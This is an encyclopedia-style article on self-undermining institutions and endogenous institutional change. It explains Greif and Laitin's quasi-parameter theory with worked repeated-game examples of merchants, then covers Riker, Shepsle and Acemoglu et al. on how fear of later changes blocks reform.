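# Self-undermining institutions and the sources of institutional change from within

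## Institutions as equilibria and the puzzle of change from within

A self-undermining institution is a social arrangement whose own effects slowly weaken people's reasons for keeping to it. A self-reinforcing institution strengthens those reasons and so becomes harder to dislodge. Economists and political scientists use "institution" to cover constitutions, property law and the customs of a trade. Since the 1990s they have argued over how institutions can change from within, without an outside shock such as a war or an economic crash.

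The argument starts from the view that an institution lasts when people who expect others to follow it have reason to follow it too. In the United States, people nearly always drive on the right because, as Greif and Kingston (2011) explain in *Institutions*, each driver expects the others to keep right and wants to avoid an accident. The law also requires it, but on a busy road a driver who had never heard of the law would still keep right. Laws without this kind of support fare worse. In their example, drivers widely ignore the speed limit of 65 miles an hour on Massachusetts highways because police officers sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68. A law that put women on the right-hand side and men on the left would fail at once, because obeying it would mean driving into oncoming traffic.

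### What counts as an institution

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of institutions. Greif (2000), in *Historical (and Comparative) Institutional Analysis*, listed five then in use: the rules of the game in a society, organisations such as firms and parliaments, shared beliefs, norms that people have internalised, and regular patterns of behaviour. Most of these refer to social facts that guide what a person does and that people produce together, though no single person controls them.

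*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) builds on that common ground and defines an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organisations that produces regular behaviour and that no individual can change alone. On the road, for example, the rule is to keep right, and drivers believe that others will. Most drivers also feel that driving on the wrong side is disgraceful, which is a norm, and the highway police are an organisation. The definition excludes passing fashions, which fits the remark in *Institutional change and institutional persistence* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2022) that institutions are meaningful only if they last to some degree.

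The usual explanation of why institutions last borrows the concept of equilibrium from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices, one for each person, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. An institution is self-enforcing when each person does best by following it, given that the others do. Police and judges count as players too, so a full explanation also has to cover why they enforce the rules, for example why an officer writes a ticket.

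There may be several equilibria, and the one a society is in need not be good. Everyone driving on the left would work as well as everyone driving on the right. Greif and Kingston describe another case, from a 1996 model by Kranton, in which people trade either through personal contacts or on the open market. If most people use personal contacts, trading partners are hard to find on the market, so each person has reason to keep using their contacts. But partners are easy to find once most people use the market, and personal ties then break down. A society may stay in whichever pattern it began with, even if the other is more efficient.

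### Cooperation that has to withstand temptation

No driver gains by swerving into the wrong lane, but most institutions are harder to sustain because somebody could profit by breaking the rules while everyone else keeps them. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Greif and Laitin use a version in which two players, such as merchants who trade with each other, each choose whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice.

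| | Second merchant cooperates | Second merchant cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First merchant cooperates** | Each gets b | First gets −k, second gets b + e |
| **First merchant cheats** | First gets b + e, second gets −k | Each gets 0 |

Here b is the payoff from honest trade, e the extra gain from cheating an honest partner, and k the loss from being cheated, all positive. If the merchants meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating brings b + e instead of b against an honest partner, and 0 instead of −k against a cheat. So both cheat and get nothing, though each could have had b if both had traded honestly.

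In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round with no known last round, so a merchant now has future payoffs to lose. How much those payoffs matter depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff in this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today.

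Suppose each merchant cooperates as long as both always have, and after a single act of cheating never cooperates again. Honest trade forever is then worth

V = b + δb + δ²b + δ³b + …

Multiplying the series by δ gives the same series without its first term, so V − δV = b and V = b/(1 − δ).

A merchant who cheats today gets b + e once. From the next round on both cheat, and each gets 0 forever. Honesty is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

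b/(1 − δ) ≥ b + e.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ), which is positive, gives

b ≥ (b + e) − δ(b + e).

Subtracting b from both sides and moving the last term across leaves δ(b + e) ≥ e, or

**δ ≥ e/(b + e).**

Cooperation is self-enforcing if the merchants are at least this patient. Waiting to cheat does not make cheating profitable, since a merchant faces the same comparison in every round.

The loss k drops out of the sum because a merchant who is thinking of cheating never expects to be the honest one in a dishonest exchange. But the threat of retaliation is credible only because of k. Once both merchants expect cheating, one who returned to honesty alone would get −k instead of 0, so each has good reason to keep retaliating.

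If honest trade pays 3 and cheating adds 1, the threshold for δ is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, so even rather impatient merchants will deal honestly. If cheating adds 9, the threshold rises to 9/12, or 0.75. But permanent cheating on both sides is an equilibrium at every value of δ, so even two very patient merchants will go on cheating if each expects the other to cheat.

The quantities b, e, k and δ are the parameters of this game, the features of the situation that the analysis takes as fixed. Greif and Laitin mention wealth, attitudes to risk and the number of players as other examples of parameters. The analysis is supposed to explain what the players do, given the parameters.

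An equilibrium usually survives fairly large changes in its parameters. If two merchants have a discount factor of 0.8, honest trade pays 3 and the gain from cheating is 1, the payoff from honest trade could fall to 0.25 before cheating became the better choice. Until then, a bad harvest or a new toll would make both merchants poorer but leave them honest. Game theorists had mostly explained institutional change as the result of something outside the institution moving a parameter so far that the old behaviour was no longer the best choice.

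### Hall and Taylor's objection

The derivation explains why cooperation lasts, but it leaves no way for anything the merchants do in the game to end it. The values of b, e and δ are the same in every round, so if δ is above the threshold in the first round, it is above the threshold in every later round.

Hall and Taylor (1996), in *Political Science and the Three New Institutionalisms*, made this into a general complaint about rational choice institutionalism, one of the three schools of research they reviewed. This school explains institutions by the strategic calculations of the people who live under them. Hall and Taylor thought it was strong on why institutions persist but weak on where they come from. People who set out to create a new institution already live under existing ones, and if those are an equilibrium, "it is not obvious why the actors would agree to a change". If everyone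 is already doing what is best for them, it seems that change can come only from outside.

That last step is stronger than anything Hall and Taylor wrote. They called the matter a contradiction and asked for a better theory of equilibria that move over time. Eight years later, Greif and Laitin concluded that changes in a self-enforcing institution "must have an exogenous origin". They presented this conclusion as a problem they wanted to solve, and they accepted that the criticism of earlier game theory was basically fair.

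Strictly speaking, the argument has a gap, because an equilibrium rules out only gains from switching alone, and people sometimes act together. No single driver can move a country from driving on the right to driving on the left, but a government could, by naming a date and convincing everyone that everyone else would comply. Greif and Kingston see the making of formal rules this way, as an attempt to shift many people's expectations at once. The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because even a beneficial joint move faces obstacles. Greif and Laitin list the burden of organising it, the temptation to leave that burden to others, quarrels over who gains, and uncertainty about the alternative. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had already argued that people hesitate to change rules because they cannot tell how the new ones will affect decisions nobody has yet foreseen. Hall and Taylor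 thought this made the puzzle worse, since it added one more reason for institutions to stay as they are.

Another exception arises when people agree at the outset that the rules will change if some later event occurs. If it does occur, the change is part of the original equilibrium. Greif and Laitin allow for this, but they think it more realistic to assume that people do not foresee the long-run effects of the institutions they set up.

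Dropping the assumption that people are calculators does not make change any easier to explain. Hall and Taylor had some sympathy with objections to that assumption. They point out that anyone who has waited at a red light on an empty street knows that people do not keep rules only out of calculation, and that the payoffs in game-theoretic models are often arbitrary or without support in data. But on the rival view, which stresses habit and culture, people take many institutions so much for granted that they never examine them, and the institutions shape even the reforms that people can imagine. Historical institutionalists, who study how early choices constrain later ones, divide the past into long stretches of continuity and short "critical junctures" when much changes together. They generally attribute these junctures to economic crisis or military conflict, and Hall and Taylor found that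 many of them had no well-developed explanation beyond that.

It has also prompted much research. In *The three institutionalisms and institutional dynamics*, Koning (2015) judged that the old criticism of institutional research as too static had become increasingly unwarranted.

### Change from inside and change from outside

Institutional change is exogenous when something outside the institution causes it, and endogenous when the institution's own effects do. In Greif and Kingston's account, the medieval Champagne fairs changed endogenously. Merchants from all over Europe made contracts there that no state could enforce. If a merchant cheated a stranger from another town, the stranger's community held the merchant's whole town responsible, and the town then punished him. This made it safe to trade with people one might never meet again, so trade grew. That growth created pressure to replace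 collective responsibility with state courts that could jail a trader or seize his goods. If an invading army had closed the fairs, the change would have been exogenous.

Real cases are seldom so simple. To call the end of collective responsibility endogenous, a historian has to show that the system itself caused the growth in trade, or a good part of it, and that trade would not have grown as much without it. Internal and external causes can also combine. Suppose that a war scare makes merchants less patient and δ drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Honest trade survives if the threshold is 0.25 but collapses if it is 0.75, and a chronicler would probably blame the war scare for the collapse. But if the threshold had risen from 0.25 to 0.75 because years of peaceful trade had made cheating more lucrative, the war scare is only part of the explanation.

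In *Explanations of Institutional Change* (2021), Gerschewski argued for separating the source of a change from its speed. Earlier research had concentrated on sudden shocks from outside and gradual change from inside, so it tended to overlook slow pressure from outside and abrupt breaks that an institution brings on itself. The speed of a collapse is therefore poor evidence of whether its cause was internal or external.

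There are three main answers to the puzzle. The first is unnoticed erosion. Greif and Laitin argue that an institution slowly changes what they call quasi-parameters, features of the situation that its participants treat as fixed, until following it is no longer in the participants' interest. The second is foreseen reform, in which people with power over the rules make or block a change based on the further changes they expect it to cause. The third is policy feedback, in which a policy creates its own supporters or opponents, who then decide what happens to it.

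Whether institutions can change from within or only through outside shocks matters to anyone drafting an agreement in a period of rapid change. Drafters fit the terms to the gains, temptations and degree of patience they can observe at the time, and any of these may be quite different a few years later. The agreement may then collapse before anyone has prepared a replacement. It may also last too long, because no party can do better by leaving alone even when the terms suit nobody. If only an outside shock can alter the agreement, it will come up for revision when the shock arrives, which may be in the middle of a crisis. Drafters therefore need to know whether the agreement will bring about its own revision, and whether it will do so while the parties can still agree on what should come next.

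## Greif and Laitin's theory of unnoticed erosion

In the merchants' game, the payoff from honest trade is the same in every round. Greif and Laitin dropped that assumption in their 2004 theory, which explains how an institution can erode while people still follow it. Greif restated and extended the theory in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006).

### Quasi-parameters

A quasi-parameter is a feature of the situation that the institution gradually changes, but whose small changes do not lead anyone to act differently. An economist can treat such a feature as fixed when studying whether honest trade is self-enforcing this year, but predicting whether it will still be self-enforcing in fifty years requires working out how honest trade will change that feature over that time.

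Greif and Laitin think that almost every institution has side effects of this kind. They mention effects on wealth, identity, knowledge, where people live and what work they specialise in, all of which game theorists usually hold constant. One of their examples comes from a 2003 book on political survival by Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. A ruler needs the support of a winning coalition, drawn from all the people with a say in choosing the leader. The smaller the coalition's share of that group, the longer it stays loyal and the longer the ruler lasts. But people outside the coalition then have a reason to emigrate, and as they leave, the coalition's share grows and its loyalty weakens. In any one year the share looks fixed, though the ruler's long stay in office is slowly raising it.

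An institution is self-reinforcing if its effects on quasi-parameters make it self-enforcing in a wider range of situations, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. In the merchants' game, the range is all discount factors of at least e/(b + e). If years of trade raise b from 3 to 9 while e stays at 1, the threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.1, and honest trade can survive among much less patient merchants.

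An institution can gain political support even as it becomes less beneficial. Greif and Laitin's example is a public pension. If it works well, people live longer, and they have fewer children because they no longer need their children's support in old age. With more pensioners and fewer workers, the payoff from the scheme declines, but its political support grows because a larger share of voters are old.

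Either process may have no visible effect on people's behaviour until a shock occurs, such as the war scare in the earlier example.

### Why people carry on as before

Greif and Laitin give three reasons to expect people to keep to the old behaviour while the conditions behind it change: knowledge, attention and coordination.

Textbook game theory assumes that players know one another's payoffs and patience, or at least attach the right probabilities to them. Real merchants know much less, and most could not do the calculations. But they know a rule that everyone in the trade has heard, and they have long experience of people acting on it. Greif and Laitin rely on a 1993 result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer about players who know only their own payoffs and discount factor. If each player starts with a guess that gives some probability, however small, to what the others will actually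 do, they learn to predict one another and reach an equilibrium, or come very close to one. A publicly known rule can supply the starting guess. The proof assumes that people revise their beliefs by the laws of probability. People often fail to do this, but Greif and Laitin argue that those who fail would need rules even more.

This reliance on rules also makes slow change hard to detect. A merchant who cannot see other people's payoffs has to judge by their conduct, and if their conduct has not changed, he can reasonably guess that their situation has not either. Because every merchant reasons this way, each one's steady behaviour reassures the others, even if each privately finds that honesty pays less than it used to.

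Attention matters because people have little to spare, and institutions are useful in large part because they let people stop thinking about the matters they settle. Few shopkeepers ask themselves every morning whether to give the right change. People may therefore miss a shift that they would have spotted immediately if they had been looking for it, and those who do spot it may have good reason not to mention it.

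Coordination is an obstacle even when everyone can see the change. Several patterns of behaviour may be self-enforcing under the new conditions. Nobody knows which one the others will choose, so the old pattern remains the safest guess about what they will do.

Greif added habit as a fourth reason and widened the definition of a quasi-parameter. In the 2004 version, small changes in a quasi-parameter did not affect behaviour because people failed to recognise, observe or understand them. In the 2006 version, people may fully understand the changes and still behave as before because they cannot coordinate on anything else. The theory therefore applies to more cases, but "unnoticed erosion" describes only some of them.

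### How slow erosion ends in a sudden crisis

Once erosion has gone so far that the old behaviour is no longer in people's interest, they still have to discover this. According to Greif and Laitin, they do so when someone risks breaking the rule, or when someone who understands the situation better acts on that understanding and so reveals it to everyone else. Both take time, so an institution can outlive the conditions that supported it. It may then end very quickly, because people who kept to the rule when they saw others doing so now see others breaking it and do the same.

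The result resembles what evolutionary biologists call punctuated equilibrium, long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. Greif and Laitin think the bursts in institutional history are partly an illusion, because the change has been going on all along and the crisis reveals that the old behaviour is no longer an equilibrium.

Erosion may also come to light when someone tries to use something that has withered. Greif and Laitin cite a 1999 study of France by Levy. As the French state took more control of the economy, it bypassed local business associations and eventually undermined them. In the 1980s the left tried to revive the economy from the bottom up with the help of small and medium-sized local firms, but found no organised partner to work with.

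Greif also describes erosion that people notice. If they can see a quasi-parameter changing and understand why it matters, they realise that the old behaviour is becoming less secure and can bring in new rules or organisations to support it before it fails. The change is then likely to be deliberate and gradual. People who dislike an institution can also speed up its decline by pooling their resources and rewarding others for behaving differently. Once enough people have switched, switching becomes the best choice for the rest, and the rewards can stop.

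### The model

The appendix to the 2004 article adds erosion to the merchants' game by letting b vary. Whenever both merchants cooperate, b changes by a fixed amount ε in the next round. Honest trade therefore makes later honest trade more rewarding if ε is positive and less rewarding if it is negative. The gain from cheating e, the loss from being cheated k and the discount factor δ do not change.

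What happens next depends on what the merchants know. Suppose first that they are ignorant of the process. In each round they see the current value of b and assume that it will never change. They therefore make the same comparison as in the ordinary repeated game, and cooperate in round t if

**δ ≥ e/(b_t + e).**

If b falls, the right-hand side rises. Because b falls by the same amount every round, it eventually drops below any given level. So for any degree of patience and any starting value of b, cooperation eventually ends.

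Suppose b starts at 10 and falls by 0.1 after each honest round, with e = 5, k = 15 and δ = 0.8. The threshold starts at 5/15, or 0.33, far below the merchants' actual patience of 0.8. They stop cooperating when the threshold, 5/(b + 5), exceeds 0.8, which happens when b falls below 1.25. If the first round is round 0, then b_t = 10 − 0.1t, so they cooperate through round 87 and cheat from round 88 on.

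| Round | b | Threshold for δ | With δ = 0.8 | If δ drops to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.33 | honest trade | honest trade |
| 25 | 7.5 | 0.40 | honest trade | honest trade |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | honest trade | honest trade |
| 70 | 3.0 | 0.63 | honest trade | collapse |
| 87 | 1.3 | 0.79 | honest trade | collapse |
| 88 | 1.2 | 0.81 | collapse | collapse |

A record of only the merchants' conduct would show 88 honest rounds followed by cheating, even though b declines steadily throughout, with no unusual change at round 88.

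Suppose a war scare cuts δ to 0.6 for a single round. In round 50, honest trade survives the scare because the threshold is only 0.5. In round 70, the same scare ends it. Honest trade may not resume even after δ returns to 0.8, which is above the threshold, because mutual cheating is also an equilibrium and each merchant now expects the other to cheat. If δ fell to 0.6 in round 50 and stayed there, honest trade would end in round 67 instead of round 88.

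Greif and Laitin also consider merchants who know exactly how b changes. Their Claim 1 is that cooperation is then self-enforcing over a larger range of discount factors if b is rising than if it is constant. A merchant who knows that b will rise by ε expects at least b + ε in every later round. The gain from cheating, e, therefore has to be set against a future worth at least (b + ε)δ/(1 − δ), and honesty is the better choice if

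**δ ≥ e/(b + e + ε).**

With b = 10, e = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 5/15.1, slightly less than 5/15. The true threshold is a little lower, since the proof includes only the first increase in b, which keeps rising. After 100 rounds, b is 20 and the threshold has fallen much further, to about 0.2, so such an institution is most fragile when it is young.

Claim 2 concerns a falling b, and its result is much more drastic. If the merchants know about the decline, they never cooperate. After 100 honest rounds b would be zero, and from then on honest trade would bring nothing or a loss, so there must be a last honest round. In that round honesty pays b and cheating pays b + 5. Being honest brings no later reward, because both merchants will cheat from then on whatever happens now. So both cheat in that round too. The round before it then becomes the last honest one, and the same argument applies,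 all the way back to round 0. Game theorists call this unravelling.

Knowledge makes the merchants worse off here. At the start, the ignorant merchants' future honest trade is worth about 48 in present value, whereas the well-informed merchants get nothing.

### Does foresight always destroy cooperation?

Greif and Laitin prove Claim 2 in a single sentence. It holds for the numbers above, but it depends on two conditions.

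One condition is that b keeps falling until cooperation is no longer worthwhile. The appendix ensures this by assuming that b falls by the same amount after every honest round, without limit. If b instead never dropped below 2, the threshold at that floor would be 5/7, or about 0.71, and merchants with a discount factor of 0.8 could trade honestly forever. There would be no last honest round for the argument to start from. In every earlier round the future would be worth at least as much as it is at the floor, so merchants who foresaw the whole decline would cooperate from the beginning. With a floor of 1, the threshold would be 5/6, or about 0.83, and cooperation among these merchants would still fail.

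The other condition, which the appendix does not state, is that k is large. In this model b falls only when both merchants cooperate, so they could keep it at 10 for ever by taking turns at cheating each other. If k were 2, the victim in each round would lose 2 and the cheat would gain 15. To a merchant whose turn it was to be the victim, the arrangement would be worth

(−2 + 0.8 × 15)/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 27.8,

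compared with 0 if the merchant refused and all goodwill ended. Both would keep to it. They could even manage some honest rounds first, since a merchant who cheated out of turn would lose the whole arrangement. When k is 15, as in the example, the victim loses at least as much as the cheat gains, so no pattern of one-sided cheating can leave both merchants better off.

The level at which an institution's returns stop declining matters more in practice. Returns often decline without vanishing, and if they level off high enough, people can keep cooperating even when they are fully aware of the decline. Greif also points out that far more behaviour can be self-enforcing if people do not know when an institution will collapse than if they do.

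Greif and Laitin also note that one party often sees the erosion and has little incentive to tell the others. For example, suppose that only one merchant knows b is falling. Telling the partner would end honest trade at once. The merchant does better to say nothing, trade honestly through round 86, and cheat in round 87, just before the partner would have stopped anyway. Cheating then brings 6.3 in the final round instead of 1.3. Cheating any earlier would sacrifice rounds of honest trade that are still worth having.

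If both merchants learn of the decline at the same time, their trade collapses immediately. Suppose this happens in round 30, when b is 7 and the threshold is only 0.42. Merchants unaware of the decline would have kept trading for almost 60 more rounds. The news alone ends their trade, even though that day's payoffs have not changed.

The ignorant merchants are rather strange, because they see b fall 87 times and each time assume it will not fall again. People who cannot observe the quasi-parameter at all would be more plausible, as would a decline so slow that each generation grows up taking its own level as normal. Greif and Laitin have such cases in mind in the body of the article, where people may fail to observe a change or grasp what it implies, but they model these cases more crudely in the appendix.

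### Conditions for survival, and institutional refinement

Greif and Laitin conclude that an institution will change from within if its effects constantly undermine the behaviour associated with it. They also conclude that an institution can last only if the range of situations in which that behaviour is self-enforcing does not shrink.

Both statements are slightly too strong. If b falls by 0.1 after the first honest round, by 0.05 after the second, by 0.025 after the third, and so on, it never drops below 9.8, and the threshold never rises above 0.34. Honest trade then undermines itself in every round but still lasts for ever among ignorant merchants with a discount factor of 0.8. The appendix excludes this case by making every step the same size. An institution cannot survive erosion that eventually crosses the threshold, but that is a less striking claim, and a historian can check it only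 by estimating how far the erosion will go.

People can also repair an institution. Greif and Laitin argue that people seldom respond to failure by breaking cleanly with the past, because they still have the old rules, beliefs, norms and organisations to build with. Instead, they add or alter an element and keep the rest, which is called "institutional refinement". In medieval Genoa, for example, the feuding clans remained but hired an outsider to govern the city. Greif and Kingston describe what looks like a modern case. Traders on the auction site eBay at first relied on feedback from other users to decide whom to trust. As the site grew in the late 1990s, feedback was no longer enough, so eBay sustained the same behaviour by gradually adding formal rules to discourage cheating, settle disputes and prevent illegal trades.

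Refinement may not stop the underlying erosion. Suppose that in round 80 the two merchants hire an inspector, at negligible cost, who makes cheating harder and cuts e from 5 to 2. The threshold drops from 0.71 to 0.5, but b still falls by 0.1 a round, so honest trade ends in round 96 instead of round 88. To keep trading honestly, the merchants must either stop the decline in b or keep making repairs.

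Greif and Laitin also conjecture that institutions typically tend to strengthen themselves at first and weaken later. When a rule is new, nobody can be sure that others will follow it. Each time they do, the doubt shrinks and following the rule becomes more attractive. Once the doubt is gone, further compliance adds little to the rule's appeal, and the slow effects on quasi-parameters begin to matter.

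The model in the appendix cannot produce this pattern of early strengthening and later weakening, because b moves in only one direction, but a small extension can. In the extension, each merchant starts out thinking the other is equally likely to always cheat or to trade honestly until cheated. Honesty in the first round then risks a loss of 15 and is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.67. After one honest round the doubt is gone and the threshold drops to 0.34. It then climbs slowly to 0.8 as b declines. The conjecture is therefore coherent, and the early strengthening can be very quick. Greif and Laitin's evidence for it is mainly their account of Genoa, and they present the idea as something for others to test. They allow that the later changes may go either way, since some institutions continue to strengthen themselves.

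### Why repeated games, and what critics say

Greif and Laitin use repeated games to study institutional change, even though a repeated game is by definition the same every time. They considered dynamic games, in which today's choices alter tomorrow's game and the players take this into account, but rejected them. Dynamic games require people to know how their institutions will affect wealth, identity and so on decades ahead, and to work out their best plan accordingly. Greif and Laitin thought this too demanding for a general theory. They judged repeated games to be closer to how people see their surroundings, as more or less stable. Economists can then study change by combining their own knowledge of the slow processes with a conjecture about what the participants know.

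The theory depends heavily on that conjecture. In the worked example, the same merchants with the same payoffs cooperate for 88 rounds or not at all, depending on whether they understand their situation. Researchers applying the theory to Genoa or any other historical case have to establish from the records what people knew, which is harder than establishing how rich they were. Greif and Laitin conceded that later work would benefit from a more explicitly dynamic framework.

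Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, call the idea of a quasi-parameter "ingenious" because it separates whether an institution is in equilibrium from whether it is stable over time. It also lets the same mechanisms explain both stability and change, and allows pressure to build gradually before anything visible happens.

Aydinonat and Ylikoski's main objection is that quasi-parameters are "just placeholders". The theory does not predict which features of a society an institution will change, or in which direction. An economist has to decide this case by case, by looking at what happened. They also argue that the formal models add little to the historical studies, because the context and historical detail would explain nearly as much without them.

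The first half of this objection seems right, and Greif and Laitin come close to admitting it. They write that the line between parameters and quasi-parameters rests on empirical observation, that they have not explored which features of institutions lead to reinforcement or undermining, and that the theory remains slightly tautological until someone tests it on new cases. The second half is less convincing. Without the algebra, it would be difficult to see that foresight prevents cooperation if the returns fall towards nothing but may leave cooperation unharmed if they level off, though historians hardly need algebra to know that growing wealth can make rivals quarrel.

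Aydinonat and Ylikoski also complain that such models usually assume that the players are alike, the rules are clear and compliance is unproblematic. They point to a source of change that the theory of erosion leaves out, which the political scientists Farrell and Héritier found in the European Union. The member states write ambiguous treaties, and the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission bargain over what the treaties mean in daily practice. The informal rules that emerge may shift power from one body to another, and the member states have to take these rules into account when they write the next treaty. This kind of change is gradual and comes from within, but the parties know it is happening because they are bargaining over it.

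## How fear of later changes blocks or shapes reform

In the second account of change from within, people know, like the bargainers in the European Union, that a new rule may give someone else control over the rules. They may reject a reform they would otherwise like because of the later changes it would lead to.

### Losers turn against the rules

The idea grew out of a problem with voting. Suppose three legislators have money for one project and rank the options as follows.

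| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | road | school | clinic |
| **Ben** | school | clinic | road |
| **Cleo** | clinic | road | school |

Ann and Cleo prefer the road to the school, Ann and Ben prefer the school to the clinic, and Ben and Cleo prefer the clinic to the road. Whichever project wins, two of the three people prefer another. Theorists had shown that this situation is not unusual. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle 1980) describes majority rule as "almost always in disequilibrium" unless something artificially restricts what people want.

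Real legislatures do make decisions that last. In *The Rules of the Game* (2016), Shepsle returns to his 1979 explanation that procedure keeps most alternatives from coming to a vote. Suppose the rules require a vote between the school and the clinic, and then a vote between the winner and the road. If everyone votes sincerely, the school beats the clinic, the road beats the school, and the legislators build the road. Shepsle called such a result a structure-induced equilibrium because it comes from the rules as much as from the voters' wishes.

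The political scientist William Riker objected that people choose the rules too. Ben and Cleo both prefer the clinic to the road, and they can get it by changing the voting order so that the clinic comes last. Ann and Ben would then want the school to come last, and after that Ann and Cleo would want the road last again. The legislators would cycle through voting orders instead of projects. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) concluded that people who keep losing under a set of rules will try to change them, and will often succeed. He called institutions "congealed tastes", which last longer than ordinary preferences but, in his view, are unstable for the same reason.

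Legislatures rewrite their procedures less often than they would if Riker were completely right. Shepsle and his collaborators gave several reasons. Changing the rules usually takes more than a simple majority. People who challenge the existing rules and fail may be punished by those in control, so fewer try. A reform also has to beat one definite alternative, the rules already in force, as the United States Constitution had to beat the Articles of Confederation. Uncertainty also discourages change because, as Shepsle pointed out, nobody can tell which future decisions a new rule will affect.

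These replies explain why rules change less often than Riker feared, but they don't refute his basic point. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, restate the remaining disagreement as a condition for survival: a set of rules lasts as long as no decisive coalition both wants to replace it and can. Whether a coalition wants to replace the rules depends partly on what it expects to happen afterwards.

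### A model of who decides next

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, built a general model of expectations about later changes. Society is always in one of a limited number of states, such as a constitution, a ruling coalition or the membership of a club. The state determines each person's payoff per period and which groups are winning coalitions, meaning groups with enough power to choose the next state. A winning coalition remains winning if more people join it, and two groups with no members in common cannot both be winning.

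In each period, a winning coalition can keep the current state or move to another, which may have different winning coalitions. A state is dynamically stable if no winning coalition in it chooses to leave when everyone correctly anticipates the changes that would follow.

The model assumes that people are patient enough to care mainly about where society ends up rather than the steps on the way. It also assumes that people incur a loss, which can be very small, whenever society changes state. This discourages moves that achieve nothing, such as passing through several states and returning to the start. Finally, it assumes that the preferences of winning coalitions do not run in a circle. This excludes Riker's problem, so the results do not apply to Ann, Ben and Cleo.

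The main theorem derives the stable states from three requirements. Society moves to a new state only if a winning coalition prefers it to the present one. The new state must be stable. And society does not pass up a stable state that a winning coalition would prefer to the one it ends in. The starting state then determines where society can end up, and a further condition on preferences narrows the possibilities to one.

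A second theorem obtains the same stable states from a game in which people take turns making proposals and voting on them. This supports the three requirements, which might otherwise look like wishful thinking about how groups behave. Another theorem gives sufficient conditions for preferences not to form a cycle. Roughly, the states can be arranged along a line, for instance from less to more democratic, people's preferences follow the same order, and power shifts along the line in an orderly way.

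Purges illustrate how fear of later changes can block reform. Suppose a junta divides its spoils equally, and any majority can expel the rest. A junta of three will not last, because two members can expel the third, and the remaining pair is safe, since one person is not a majority of two. In a junta of four, three members could expel the fourth and take larger shares, but one of those three would then be expelled next. If expulsion is bad enough, for instance because it means a firing squad, nobody who might be next will agree to the first purge, so the junta of four survives.

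In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, any arrangement is stable when the alternatives that enough people prefer are themselves unstable. Even making an alternative safer can therefore bring down the existing arrangement. If members of a junta of three became unable to expel one another, the junta of four would be in danger.

### Three regimes

The same logic applies to political reform. Suppose an elite runs a country as an absolute monarchy. It can keep that regime or move to a constitutional monarchy, which would make property safer and enrich both the elite and the middle class. But the middle class would then have the power to choose the next regime, and it would like democracy best. The numbers below are made up, but the result depends on how the elite ranks the regimes.

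| | Absolute monarchy | Constitutional monarchy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elite's payoff per period** | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| **Middle class's payoff per period** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Who chooses the next regime** | elite | middle class | middle class |

We can find the stable regimes by working backward from democracy, which is stable because the middle class is in charge and has no better option. Constitutional monarchy is unstable because the middle class would move on to democracy. An elite considering a constitutional monarchy must therefore expect a payoff of 6 for one period, then 1 in every later period under democracy.

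With a discount factor of δ, keeping the absolute monarchy is worth 4/(1 − δ) to the elite, and reform is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Reform is the better choice if

6 + δ/(1 − δ) > 4/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 6 − 5δ > 4, or

**δ < 0.4.**

Only a fairly impatient elite will reform. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, absolute monarchy is worth 40 to the elite and reform is worth only 15. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a lasting constitutional monarchy to absolute monarchy, but neither can get it. It would be worth 60 to the elite, and 30 to the middle class, which gets 10 under absolute monarchy.

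The middle class would gladly promise to stop at a constitutional monarchy, but once in power it would get 5 per period from breaking the promise and 3 from keeping it. The elite could not retaliate in the next round, as a cheated merchant can, because the reform would have taken away the power it needed.

Longer time horizons therefore do not always improve institutions. Patience keeps merchants honest because they have future trade to lose, but it leads an elite to refuse a reform that would help everyone, because the elite has future power to lose. An impatient elite accepts the reform for its immediate gains and leaves its successors to deal with democracy.

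This is strategic stability, in which an institution survives because those who could improve it fear the further changes that would follow. It is a serious version of the slippery slope argument because, in the three-regime example, the first step changes who decides on the second. If the same people decided on both, taking the first step would not commit them to the second. A club has the same problem when its present members want to admit ten more people but know that, with those ten voting, the club would go on to admit fifty.

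### Why forbidding later change may not help

A clause in the new constitution forbidding democracy would not solve the elite's problem, because the middle class decides what happens in a constitutional monarchy, including whether the clause is enforced. If the clause worked, the elite would move to a constitutional monarchy at once. But it gives the elite only a legal right to stop further change, while the middle class has the de facto power to bring it about. In the model, winning coalitions are the groups that can actually get their way, and these may differ from the groups that the law puts in charge.

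Muthoo and Shepsle make the difference precise. They begin with a full game of every move a person could physically make, and define an institution as a "pruning" of that game, with certain moves removed. The forbidden moves are still physically possible. For example, Sulla's army was not allowed inside the gates of Rome, but he marched it in and revised the constitution, and Caesar did much the same some forty years later.

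Shepsle argues that a self-governing group, such as a parliament, can break any promise it makes to itself. For example, in 1890 the Democratic minority in the United States House of Representatives was blocking business by refusing to answer roll calls. Members who did not answer did not count towards the quorum, the number who had to take part for a vote to be valid. On 30 January, 161 members voted yes, 2 voted no and 165 Democrats did not answer. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the doors locked and told the clerk to record the silent members as present. No rule allowed this, but a majority backed him, and two weeks later the House added his method to its rules.

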